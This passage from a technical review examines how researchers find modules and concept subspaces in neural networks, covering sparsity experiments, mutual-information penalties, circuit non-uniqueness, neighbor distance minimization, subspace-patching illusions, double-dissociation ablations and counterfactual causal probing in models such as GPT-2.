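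Digit recognition may not have a modular solution, and Lange and colleagues think the two families might agree better on more structured tasks or in larger networks. The Hessian measure also averages over inputs before taking the absolute value, so an interaction that is positive on half the inputs and equally negative on the rest would average to zero.

### Two modules that need one bit from each other

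Béna and Goodman (2021, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*) compared criteria on a task with known parts, using a network whose modules they built in advance. The network had two groups of 100 recurrent units, and each group received a different handwritten digit. The network had to report one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. Each group could therefore identify its digit and send the other group only one fact, whether the digit was odd or even. Sending that fact takes 1 bit, while sending the digit's identity takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits.

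The researchers varied p, the fraction of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction that the network could use. They calculated Q from the connections, rather than from similarities between units, which gives

Q = (1 − p) / 2(1 + p).

Its maximum for two equal groups is 0.5, when nothing connects them. They then measured specialisation in three ways. First, they retrained a small readout behind a five-unit bottleneck to see which digit it could recognise from each group. Second, they found the 5% of weights that best recognised one digit and counted how many lay in each group. Third, they measured how strongly each group's activity followed each digit.

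| Q | Connections used | Number each way | Specialisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 18% | about 1,800 | little or none |
| 0.40 | 11% | about 1,100 | starts to rise substantially by the weight measure |
| 0.49 | 1% | about 100 | starts to rise by the other two measures |

Two groups can therefore look like clear modules in a wiring diagram while each handles both digits. The task did not require this, since 1 bit each way was enough. Each connection can carry a new number, rather than a single bit, at every time step, so even a few connections could transmit far more than the task needs. Training included no incentive to limit this extra communication.

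In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) repeated the experiment with groups of 25 units and found only weak specialisation even when Q was above 0.4. They replaced the weight measure with ablation, removing one group and testing how well a readout trained on both groups could still recognise each digit. The score is highest when removing either group harms only the recognition of its own digit, which is called a double dissociation. The three measures showed similar trends.

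Probing measures how specialised a group is by training a classifier to recognise each digit from the group's activity. The accuracy is rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1, and one digit's score is subtracted from the other's. A group whose activity perfectly identifies its own digit but carries only the parity of the other would score 0.89, because knowing a digit's parity raises the chance of guessing it from 10% to 20%, or 0.11 after rescaling. Receiving the necessary parity information therefore lowers the score only slightly, so the low scores must come from groups whose activity carries much more information about the other digit, or less about their own.

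The groups specialised more when resources were limited. When both groups received both digits, they specialised mainly if each was too small to recognise two digits by itself. When each received only one digit, the number of connections had the most effect on specialisation. Specialisation also varied within a single run, and fell as soon as well-connected groups began to communicate. A pair of groups could therefore pass the test at one time step and fail it at the next.

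Specialisation also disappeared when the two digits were strongly correlated. Béna and Goodman explain that knowing one digit is then informative about the other. But the disappearance may partly result from how specialisation was measured, because a probe can predict the other digit from the correlation alone, like the earlier probe that found "duck" in the shadow track.

### Training groups of units to be independent

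Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025), in *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, approached the problem from the other side. They penalised shared information during training and left the connections free. They divided a recurrent network's units into two equal groups and minimised

task error + λ₁ × (sum of squared weights)/2 + λ₂ × Î,

where Î is an estimate of the mutual information between the groups. A second network supplies the estimate, much as FactorVAE's classifier does for total correlation.

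In one task, 40 units had to remember two independent bits, each of which changed when a pulse arrived on its own channel. In the other, the network received the sum of two chaotic signals and had to separate them. The table gives averages over 20 runs. Q for activity is calculated from the correlations between units, and Q for connections from the weights. The match with outputs is 1 when each group correlates with only one of the two outputs and 0 when the groups do not differ in how they correlate with the outputs.

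| Task and penalties | Q, activity | Match with outputs | Q, connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, both penalties | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| Signals, both penalties | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Signals, no weight penalty | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.01 |

Imposing independence tended to produce modules with different functions. Without the information penalty, the match with outputs on the memory task was only 0.07, and most units responded to both bits. All 20 networks still learned the task with the penalty.

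In half the memory runs, however, the connections never formed clear modules, a failure that the averages obscure. Tomoda and colleagues show one such network, in which one group handled both bits while the other had lost most of its connections and produced mostly noise. The penalty was still low because noise shares almost no information with the other group's activity.

The modules separated in their activity before they separated in their connections. In the ten memory runs where both kinds of separation appeared, the activity score rose within the first 300 of 1,000 training steps, and the connection score rose more gradually. The signal task showed the same order. Tomoda and colleagues suggest that specialised activity probably drives the later change in structure. The order is less surprising because the penalty acts directly on activity, while the connections need to change only as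 much as the activity requires. Without a penalty on large weights, little in training removed the connections the network no longer needed, and the structural modules almost disappeared.

Both tasks also had parts that were independent in the data. If the two bits had been correlated, the penalty would have favoured mixing them, as in VAEs, or silencing a group.

### Several circuits that pass the same causal test

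Disagreement between criteria matters more because even a single criterion can give several answers. Independence does, since many mixtures of the true factors are equally independent. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found the same problem with causal tests.

Researchers trained networks on simple logical functions, small enough for them to check every candidate explanation. In one approach, a researcher looks for a circuit, a set of units and connections that reproduces the behaviour without the rest of the network, and then interprets it. In the other, the researcher starts with an algorithm and looks for parts of the network that hold its intermediate values. The match is perfect if swapping the values in those parts between runs always changes the output as the algorithm predicts.

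In a network that computed exclusive-or (XOR), 85 circuits reproduced the output without error, and each had about 536 valid interpretations on average. The second approach, which matched algorithms to subspaces of the network, gave 159 perfect matches. More than one algorithm could match the network, and a single algorithm could match different subspaces. The number of explanations grew with the size of the network and fell when the network had to learn more tasks.

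Redundancy can produce several circuits for the same output. If the output is 1 when either of two identical units that detect ducks is 1, keeping either one alone reproduces the output. Circuits can also use different algorithms. For example, exclusive-or can be computed as "at least one but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", and the two versions use different intermediate values.

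*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* studied which conditions produce equivalent circuits in small networks trained on logical tasks. Wider hidden layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits. Training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly associated with uniqueness.

Language models are too large for anyone to check every circuit, but researchers can compare those that search methods find. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that different circuits can implement the same mechanism. In their task, a model sees a sequence such as A B C D and must continue with D when A B C appears again. They searched separately with common and rare words and found 75 circuits in five models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The circuits had different connections, but connections found only with rare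 words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model but the smallest, the connections shared across most word frequencies recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small networks to follow two rules that used different components, and the tests distinguished the two.

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) applied one software library to one task in GPT-2 small, but varied seven choices that analysts have to make, such as how to remove components and how to score the result. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared 4% of its connections. The most common description of the circuits placed the behaviour mainly in the early layers, and the next most common placed it in the late ones.

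Mahale also tested whether the circuits were interchangeable. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts, but chance would produce almost all of this agreement. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015. This low kappa is weaker evidence of different mechanisms than it appears. The smallest circuits were right only about half the time, so many of them did not explain the behaviour. The largest were right about 95% of the time and agreed on 92% of prompts, with kappa still close to zero. Two circuits with that accuracy and unrelated mistakes would agree on about 90% of prompts and have a kappa of zero. For accurate circuits, a low kappa therefore mostly means that they make their rare mistakes on different prompts.

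Whether different criteria find the same modules may also depend on the model's confidence. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation has to be unique. A pragmatic researcher might accept any explanation that helps predict and control the network's behaviour, while someone who thinks understanding requires uniqueness would need stricter criteria. They also point to a framework that validates explanations by several complementary criteria. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) defends the pragmatic view and questions the assumption that a network has one natural decomposition. It argues that researchers should judge decompositions by how well they support understanding, prediction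 and intervention, and that different purposes may call for different decompositions.

A researcher who judges modules by their usefulness still has to test them for the intended use. A circuit that contains one of the two duck units predicts the output perfectly, but the full network still identifies ducks after that unit is deleted.

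## Finding modules that do not line up with neurons

Deleting units one at a time is a poor way to find modules that do not consist of whole units. In the layer whose units hold d + s and d − s, where d is the number of ducks and s is the number of shadows, both units respond to ducks and to shadows, although each count has its own direction in activation space. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* points out that a rotation can involve every neuron in two computations without making the computations any less separate.

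Finding the right directions is the hard part, because a layer has infinitely many. One recent method looks for subspaces that share little information, without being given a list of jobs. Another starts with two named jobs and looks for a subspace for each.

### Units, rotations and other linear maps

*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla) distinguishes three levels of modularity. At the unit level, each job has its own units. At the orthogonal level, the jobs share units, but a rotation gives each job its own coordinates. At the linear level, the jobs use directions that are not perpendicular, so separating them takes a more general invertible map. Each level includes the previous one.

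The layer with d + s and d − s is modular at the orthogonal level. For the linear level, suppose the units hold d + s and s, and later layers get the duck count by subtracting the second from the first. Four ducks and two shadows give activations of 6 and 2. Removing only the ducks changes these to 2 and 2, and removing only the shadows changes them to 4 and 0. Removing the ducks lowers only the first unit, while removing the shadows lowers both equally, so the two directions are 45 degrees apart. No rotation can turn them into separate axes, but a linear map can, by outputting the first unit minus the second, along with the second unit.

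### Searching for independent subspaces

Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, start from the way networks fit many features into few dimensions, by using overlapping directions. The overlap causes little interference between features that never occur together, but more between features that often do. For example, the previous word in a text can be "the" or "under" but not both, while any previous word can occur with almost any topic. Huang and Hahn therefore expect a network to put the alternative values of one variable in a single subspace, and to put variables that occur together in subspaces perpendicular to each other.

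They checked this in the toy network that compresses features into fewer dimensions and reconstructs them. The network compressed 40 features, in two groups of 20, into 12 dimensions. On each input, a group had one active feature with probability 0.75 and none otherwise. After training, features from the same group had overlapping directions, while features from different groups were perpendicular. The separation was weaker when each group had no active feature 75% of the time, since features from different groups were then rarely active together. In a version with four groups and only 10 dimensions, two of the groups shared directions.

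To find such subspaces from activations alone, Huang and Hahn introduced neighbor distance minimization (NDM). NDM multiplies every activation vector h by a matrix R that can only rotate or reflect, so RᵀR = I. It then cuts the result, ĥ = Rh, into blocks of coordinates, one per subspace. Training adjusts R to minimise

(1/N) Σ_s Σ_n min_{m ≠ n} ‖ĥ_n^(s) − ĥ_m^(s)‖,

where ĥ_n^(s) is the part of activation n in subspace s. In words, each activation should have a close neighbour within every subspace, and the neighbour can be a different one each time.

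Suppose a three-dimensional layer holds three alternative features in its horizontal plane and another variable along its vertical axis. Projected onto the horizontal plane, every activation lies on one of three lines. A plane that contains the vertical axis mixes the two variables, so activations projected onto it spread over its whole area. With 1,000 activations spread evenly over three lines of length 1, the nearest neighbour is about 0.0015 away on average, compared with about 0.016 over a square with sides of length 1. The right division therefore gives much smaller nearest-neighbour distances.

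The objective can also be interpreted in terms of information. Statisticians can estimate a variable's entropy from the distances between neighbouring samples, because small distances mean the samples are concentrated. Rotation leaves the joint entropy of the subspaces unchanged, so reducing their separate entropies also reduces their total correlation, the quantity that FactorVAE penalises. In the layer with d + s and d − s, where d and s are independent and equal to +1 or −1, rotating to the duck and shadow directions lowers each entropy from 1.5 bits to 1, so the total correlation falls from 1 bit to zero.

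Huang and Hahn call this interpretation heuristic because the entropy estimate uses the logarithm of each distance, while NDM uses the distance itself. The two can disagree. For example, distances of 1 and 0.01 have a larger average than 0.4 and 0.4 but a smaller average logarithm. Including the logarithm did not help in their preliminary experiments.

Because NDM only rotates, it cannot produce the nonlinear mixtures that make independence an unreliable criterion in VAEs. Like linear ICA, however, it cannot identify the correct directions if the variables are independent Gaussians with equal variance.

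### When to merge two subspaces

NDM sets the number of subspaces by merging, since the rotation does not determine it. It starts with many small subspaces of equal size and regularly estimates the mutual information between each pair. It divides each estimate by the pair's total number of dimensions, merges the pairs with the highest values above a threshold, and continues to train R. It stops when no pair's value exceeds the threshold.

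In a toy network with four groups of features, NDM started with six two-dimensional subspaces. After training, two pairs had scores of 0.55 and 0.49, because each pair held parts of the same group. All other pairs scored below 0.03, so merging the pairs that scored above a threshold of 0.04 gave the correct four subspaces. NDM also found two six-dimensional subspaces in the network with 40 features, one for each group. With 160 or 400 features, the result was only close to the true division, mainly because R sometimes got stuck in a poor solution.

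The merge rule may wrongly combine modules that are correlated but can change separately. Huang and Hahn acknowledge that NDM might merge a city's continent and country even if a network stored them in separate subspaces, though they doubt that a network would naturally do so. The merged subspace would still contain both variables, but someone who treated it as one module would always swap them together.

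Whether NDM merges two subspaces also depends on their size. In the often-together pictures, the duck and shadow tracks share 0.28 bits, or 0.19 nats, the natural-logarithm unit that such estimators normally use. If each track has one dimension, the score is 0.19/2, or about 0.1, and NDM merges them at a threshold of 0.04. If each has 32 dimensions, the score is 0.19/64, or about 0.003, and they remain separate, even though their causal connection is the same in both cases.

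The rotation can do more harm than the merge. If two modules represent height and foot length, with equal variances and a correlation of 0.8, the sum and difference of these variables are less dependent on each other than the variables themselves. To the extent that NDM minimises total correlation, it will produce the sum and difference instead of the original variables, as VAEs do. These mixtures will have low mutual information, so the merge rule will not detect a problem.

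Some subspaces should be merged. Huang and Hahn compare their groups of features to the irreducible multi-dimensional features that Engels and colleagues described in 2024. The parts of such a feature depend on each other statistically, while different features are independent. For example, a network might place the seven days of the week around a circle, which takes two coordinates. Knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other, so neither makes sense as a separate module. But this definition, like the merge rule, is based on dependence in the data, not on whether someone could change one part without changing the other.

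### Tests in language models

Huang and Hahn then applied NDM to GPT-2 Small, an early language model, at four points along its residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its results. Other researchers had already found what information the model uses at these points in two tasks. One task is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The other is to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32.

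They altered five pieces of information in the prompt, one at a time, and for each alteration swapped one subspace at a time from the altered run into the original run. If a single subspace holds the information, only swapping that subspace should change the answer much. They measured how unequal the effects were with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if all subspaces have the same effect and (S − 1)/S if only one of S subspaces has any effect, which is 0.92 for 13 subspaces.

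A large subspace could score well just because it holds most of the activity. Huang and Hahn therefore also divided each effect by the subspace's number of dimensions or by its variance before calculating the coefficient. The table lists the raw version first, then the versions per dimension and per unit of variance. The feature clusters come from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to express activations as sums of a few features from a long list. Huang and Hahn grouped similar features and turned each group into a subspace.

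| Information changed | NDM | Feature clusters | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous word, layer 4 | 0.89, 0.89, 0.90 | 0.60, 0.44, 0.60 | 0.36, 0.10, 0.11 |
| Position of the repeated name, layer 6 | 0.71, 0.72, 0.83 | 0.61, 0.41, 0.67 | 0.36, 0.16, 0.16 |
| Position of the repeated name, layer 8 | 0.63, 0.70, 0.38 | 0.73, 0.39, 0.54 | 0.32, 0.11, 0.12 |
| The repeated name itself, layer 8 | 0.50, 0.55, 0.79 | 0.74, 0.31, 0.54 | 0.33, 0.10, 0.12 |
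| Starting year, layer 9 | 0.72, 0.67, 0.78 | 0.71, 0.56, 0.61 | 0.39, 0.16, 0.18 |
| Average of all 15 scores | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.21 |

NDM did best on average, but the feature clusters scored higher on raw effects in both layer 8 tests, and still did in one of them after the correction for variance. The two methods' raw effects have nearly equal averages, 0.69 and 0.68. NDM's lead therefore comes from the corrected scores, where the clusters' effects were less concentrated relative to the size of their subspaces.

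Huang and Hahn also chose NDM's settings on these same tests. Average scores for the 24 combinations they tried ranged from 0.52 to 0.71, and the table reports the best. They chose the settings for the feature clusters in the same way, so the comparison between the two methods is more reliable than the absolute scores. Training NDM on a different collection of web text, with the same model and otherwise identical settings, lowered the average from 0.71 to 0.61.

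A high score shows that one piece of information is concentrated in one subspace, but the subspace may also hold other information. To find out what else the subspaces held, Huang and Hahn looked for inputs that gave nearly the same activity within a subspace. For one occurrence of the word "a" at layer 4, one subspace held the current word, another the previous word, a third the position in the text, and a fourth the topic, which was licensing. These roles were mostly consistent across inputs. But one subspace signalled repetition when the current word was fairly rare and had appeared earlier, and otherwise held the current word. Two of the layer's 11 subspaces had no clear interpretation.

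The researchers also tried two larger models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B. They used prompts that contradict facts the model learned in training, such as "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature", followed later by "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in". The model can answer "Physics" from memory or copy "Literature" from the prompt. Replacing both mentions of Planck with an invented name prevents it from using memory, while replacing only the first makes copying harder.

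With unaltered prompts, the Qwen model gave the copied answer about 60% of the time. When Huang and Hahn swapped in the values of one 256-dimensional subspace (of 1,536 dimensions) from runs with the invented name in both places, the model always copied. Swapping in the same subspace from runs with only the first name replaced did not change the share of answers from memory. A different subspace of 64 dimensions affected copying instead. They found similar subspaces in the Gemma model, whereas random rotations and other baselines usually gave subspaces that affected both copying and recall from memory.

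This is good evidence that parts of the two routes can change separately in models of this size, but weaker evidence about what the subspaces contain. Nobody has worked out the full mechanism, and a subspace that affects copying might hold the fact that a name is repeated rather than the copied answer. The researchers again chose the settings that worked best.

### Swaps that activate a dormant pathway

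All these tests rely on subspace swaps, which can have the expected effect for the wrong reason. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example with three hidden units. For an input x, the units h₁, h₂ and h₃ hold x, 0 and x, and the output is y = 2h₂ + h₃. The third unit carries the signal. The first is disconnected, because the output does not depend on it. The second is dormant, because it is always zero but would change the output if it were not.

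We can now swap only the activity along the diagonal direction halfway between the first two units, from a run with x = 3 into a run with x = 1. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1), and the output becomes 2 + 1 = 3. This matches the x = 3 run, even though the swap leaves the third unit unchanged. The swap has this effect because it turns variation in the disconnected first unit into activity in the dormant second unit.

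Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small on the task with Mary and John. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that swapping it changes the output as intended. In one version, they searched the 3,072 hidden units of a block in layer 8 that earlier work had found to contribute little. The block writes to only 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of its hidden dimensions cannot affect the output. In the other, they searched the residual stream after the same layer. The table shows how far each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name, where 100% means no preference and higher values mean a preference for the wrong one.

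| What the researchers swapped | Hidden units of the block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activity at that point | −8% | 123.6% |

In the block, most of the effect depended on the part of the direction that later layers ignore, and swapping all of the block's activations did not produce it. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. In the residual stream, the effect remained when they removed the ignored part and when they swapped all the activations. No direction in the stream is completely disconnected from later layers, so they approximated what those layers can read with the directions read by the three attention heads most responsible for the answer.

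Huang and Hahn give three reasons why this should not undermine their results. First, NDM looks for independent subspaces rather than those whose swaps have the largest effect. Second, they applied it to the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider the illusion less likely. Third, they inspected the subspaces' contents. The first reason holds up in the example with three units. The values along the misleading diagonal and the direction perpendicular to it in the same plane are always both x/√2, so the two directions are completely dependent and NDM would avoid separating them.

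However, NDM reduces dependence without eliminating it. At the threshold used for GPT-2, two 32-dimensional subspaces can share up to 0.04 × 64 = 2.56 nats of information, or about 3.7 bits, before NDM merges them. Swapping one of them could still produce a combination that never occurs naturally.

Newer work supports the distinction between the two kinds of search. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, asked why swapping a trained direction often changes the output more than swapping the whole state. Let Δ be the difference between the two runs' states, and w the sensitivity of the output to each coordinate. If the effects of small changes are proportional to their size, swapping a direction d of length 1 has the effect

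e(d) = (w · d)(d · Δ).

The effects for a full set of perpendicular directions add up to w · Δ, the effect of swapping everything. One direction can have a larger effect than the whole swap only if the other directions together have an opposite effect. With Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), the whole swap has an effect of 1. The direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.207, and the one perpendicular to it has an effect of −0.207. A search that rewards larger effects will choose the halfway direction, although the input changes only the first coordinate.

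Tanyel and Ayvaz measured this in 14 language models with up to 32 billion parameters. In the last state before the output, directions trained with the usual objective had a larger effect than the whole swap in 1,103 of 1,168 model-task combinations. Training the directions to match the effect of the whole swap removed most of the excess. NDM does not use the effect, so it does not reward exaggerating it, though Tanyel and Ayvaz did not test NDM.

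Comparing the effect of swapping a subspace with that of swapping the whole state is a useful check on the effect's size, but it cannot show whether the direction is the right one. In the three-unit example, the misleading swap has exactly the same effect as swapping everything. The residual-stream direction that passed Makelov and colleagues' checks also had a larger effect than the whole swap (140.7% versus 123.6%). Tanyel and Ayvaz report that Wu and colleagues have disputed the original diagnosis too, replying that such effects can still be meaningful.

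### Searching for a subspace for each job

Saha and colleagues specify the two jobs in advance. They multiply a layer's activity by an invertible matrix Q and divide the result into three blocks: one for job A, one for job B and a residual for everything else. At the unit level, Q can only reorder the units. At the orthogonal level, it can only rotate the activity. At the linear level, it can also stretch and shear the activity, within a limit on how unevenly it stretches.

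The training objective depends on the network. For recurrent networks with explicit tasks, Q is trained so that a linear readout can produce task A's answers from block A and task B's answers from block B. For vision and language models, the training uses pairs of inputs that share one property but not the other. In a vision model, one pair shows the same scene in two artistic styles, and another shows two scenes in the same style. The content block should have similar values for both inputs in the first pair, and the style block should have similar values for both inputs in the second.

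The training images combine every photograph with every style, so a correlation between content and style in ordinary pictures cannot favour a subspace that mixes the two. NDM lacks this protection, but it can find modules nobody thought of, whereas this method needs two functions specified in advance and suitable examples of each.

Neither objective directly requires that removing one block spare the other job. The researchers tested that by ablation in the recurrent networks. They set one block to zero at every time step, mapped the activity back through Q⁻¹ and let the network continue. If T₁ and T₂ are the drops in accuracy on the targeted tasks, and C₁ and C₂ are the drops on the tasks that should be spared, the double dissociation index is

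DDI = max(min(T₁, T₂) − max(C₁, C₂), 0).

The index is the smaller of the two intended effects minus the larger of the two side effects. In one experiment, networks saw moving coloured dots and had to report either their motion or their colour, depending on a signal. Their accuracy was 87.2% on both tasks. Removing the motion block reduced it to 50.8% for motion and 83.6% for colour, and removing the colour block reduced it to 84.6% for motion and 55.8% for colour. The intended effects are therefore 0.364 and 0.314 and the side effects are 0.036 and 0.026, so the index is 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278. This is a stronger result than it looks, because each task had only two possible answers and a network reduced to guessing would lose only about 0.37.

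### Double dissociations in recurrent networks

The main experiment used networks of 256 recurrent units that had learned 11 tasks. Saha and colleagues compared two tasks with no obvious computation in common. One was to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, the other to report the stronger of two stimuli. Some networks used softplus units, whose output is always positive, and others used tanh units, whose output runs from −1 to 1.

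| Recurrent network | Units | Orthogonal | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

Removing units from the tanh networks would not reveal any modules. Searching for a better assignment of units to tasks raised the index only to 0.08, but a rotation revealed a clear double dissociation. The difference between the tanh and softplus networks fits the theory of Dorrell and colleagues, in which neurons are pushed to specialise only if their activity cannot be negative.

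In the motion and colour task, units and rotations both gave an index near zero, and only the linear level worked. The same networks show that predicting a variable is not enough. The single direction that best predicted motion strength explained 77% of its variance, but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so the networks' decisions evidently did not depend on that direction alone.

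A flexible enough map might create a dissociation that was not already there. Saha and colleagues tested this in the motion and colour networks with random maps that stretched the activity as unevenly as the trained ones. The random maps had an average index of 0.0009, compared with 0.261 for the trained maps, and maps trained on shuffled answers reached 0.010. The method also failed to separate pairs of tasks that share a computation. The index for comparing two stimuli immediately versus after a delay was at most 0.052, even with the most favourable settings.

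However, the researchers used a rough measure of dissociation to choose which version of each map to keep during training. They calculated the final index on new trials, which limits the advantage from this choice, but the versions they kept were still selected for dissociation.

Two blocks can show a strong double dissociation even when both tasks also depend on a shared part. In the motion and colour networks, removing the residual block reduced accuracy to about 72% on both tasks.

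### Retrieval in vision and language models

Saha and colleagues write in their abstract that ablation dissociates content from style and syntax from meaning, but the experiments they describe for vision and language models used retrieval. For each test image, they looked up the images with the most similar values in one block and counted how many had the same content or style. They did the same for sentences, counting matches in meaning or grammatical pattern.

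The table gives results for Swin-Base, an image classifier, and GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The image scores are ratios. A style score of 16.1 means that the style block found 16.1 times as many images of the same style as the content block did, and a score of 1 means that both found the same number. The sentence scores show how much worse the wrong block was at finding the single best match, from 0 (no worse) to 1 (it found none).

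| Map | Style | Content | Syntax | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordered units | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 7.2 | 2.6 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Invertible linear map | 16.1 | 5.3 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

The pattern resembles that of the tanh networks, and most of the other vision models showed it too. ResNets, a family of convolutional networks, were the main exception, because none of their blocks retrieved style well. Shuffling the content and style labels of the training images reduced the ratios to about 1. The method also failed to separate the exact content of a digit image from the digit's category, which is the correct result because the content determines the category.

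Retrieval shows how a block arranges information, but not what the network uses. It can also make results at the linear level look better than they are. An invertible map preserves all information, but it could shrink the content in the style block to a thousandth of its original scale. The nearest neighbours would then hardly depend on content, even though a later layer could scale it up again. Some of the trained maps stretched certain directions about 10,000 times as much as others. This does not affect the ablation results, because setting a block to zero removes everything in it at any scale.

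Saha and colleagues suggest removing the content block from a vision model and checking whether the model can no longer recognise objects but can still judge textures. This experiment is missing from the work on vision models.

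## Erasing and steering concepts that are correlated in text

Saha and colleagues kept content and style uncorrelated by making their own training images, but anyone editing a language model has to deal with the correlations in ordinary text. If a verb nearly always appears in the plural, knowing the verb is usually enough to predict its grammatical number. So after someone removes number from the model's activations, the remaining activity may still predict it. The removal has then failed on the independence account, though it may have worked perfectly on the causal account.

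### Erasing number without erasing the verb

*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with two verbs. Suppose a language model writes only "goes" (70% of the time) and "walk" (30%), so that one verb is always singular and the other always plural. Its activations have two perpendicular directions, one for the verb and one for its number. Deleting the number direction is the right edit, but the verb direction still reveals the number, so the remaining activity contains −0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 = 0.88 bits about number, as much as before. To reach zero, we would also have to delete the verb direction, which would leave no activity at all.

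Ordinary mutual information cannot even show which direction is which, since each of them shares 0.88 bits with number. Guerner and colleagues therefore measure the information under a different distribution. Write h∥ for the part of an activation inside the candidate subspace and h⊥ for the rest. Their counterfactual distribution is the product of the two marginals,

q(h∥, h⊥) = p(h∥) p(h⊥).

In other words, we take h∥ from one text and h⊥ from another, independently chosen text, add them, and let the model predict the next word.

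| Word | Ordinary text | Counterfactual distribution |
|---|---|---|
| goes | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| go | 0 | 0.21 |
| walks | 0 | 0.21 |
| walk | 0.30 | 0.09 |

Both verbs are now singular 70% of the time, so the verb direction carries no information about number, while the number direction still carries 0.88 bits.

Guerner and colleagues impose independence between the two parts in this calculation so that the score doesn't penalise the right subspace for a correlation. The two parts are still just as dependent in ordinary text, and the researchers think independence probably never holds for a real concept. The do-based measure of exchange similarly draws its replacement values without regard to the input. As with any swap, the mixed activations may never occur naturally, but Guerner and colleagues use the model's final activations, so no later layers can respond to them in strange ways.

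They judge a subspace by four criteria. Erasure requires the rest of the activation to contain no information about the concept, and encapsulation requires the subspace to contain all of it. Stability requires the rest to keep all other information the activation contains about the next word, and containment requires the subspace to contain none of that other information. In the table, C is the concept, X is the next word, H is the whole activation, and I_q is mutual information under the counterfactual distribution. The ideal score is 1 in every row.

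| Criterion | Score | English number, GPT-2 Large | English number, Llama 2 | French gender, French GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 1 − I_q(C;H⊥) / I(C;H) | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Encapsulation | I_q(C;H∥) / I(C;H) | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Stability | I_q(X;H⊥\|C) / I(X;H\|C) | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Containment | 1 − I_q(X;H∥\|C) / I(X;H\|C) | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.93 |

One score exceeds 1 because the numerator and denominator use different distributions. Optimising these scores directly would take too much computation, so the researchers found each one-dimensional subspace with LEACE, an existing erasure method that relies on ordinary correlations.

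Removing the direction for grammatical number in English hardly affected the other information about the next word, but it left almost a quarter of the information about number. The model's choice between singular and plural changes with the rest of the activation, so this remainder is not just a correlation. Guerner and colleagues could not tell whether the direction LEACE produced was slightly wrong or the model does not store number in a purely linear way.

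GPT-2 Large's erasure score would have been 0.69 instead of 0.78 if it had been calculated with ordinary mutual information. The gap was usually much larger for concepts in restaurant reviews, such as whether the writer liked the food or the service. The ordinary score would therefore have underestimated how well LEACE had found those directions.

To steer the models, the researchers replaced an activation's number component with one from a text that called for the other number. Both English models then chose the verb form for the new number almost as often as they had chosen the correct form before the swap. The swap worked well even though the direction holds only about half of the information, perhaps because choosing between two forms requires only a shift toward the right one. The same swap failed for French gender. Guerner and colleagues attribute this to the French model, which was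 smaller and had less training data. Small English models had also done worse on number.

They also tested the swap on reviews that people had rewritten to change one aspect, such as the noise level, which show how a classifier's rating should respond to that change. For five-star ratings by the language model BERT, swapping instead of erasing reduced the error in the direction of the predicted change from 0.77 to 0.58, where 0 is a perfect match. For GPT-2, the error fell only from 1.00 to 0.99.

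### Concepts that can vary freely

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, call two concepts causally separable if every combination of their values is possible. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. The contrasts English–French and English–Russian are not separable, because no word can be switched to French and to Russian at once. The definition resembles a product range, but it concerns possible words rather than recorded activity. It doesn't involve probabilities, so gender and language would still be separable even if French text were overwhelmingly about men.

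A steering vector should change one concept without affecting any concept that is separable from it. To see what this requires, we need the last step of a language model. The model turns the text so far, x, into a vector λ(x), and has another vector γ(y) for each word y in its vocabulary. The probability of y is proportional to exp(λ(x) · γ(y)), so the log-odds of "queen" against "king" are

λ(x) · (γ(queen) − γ(king)).

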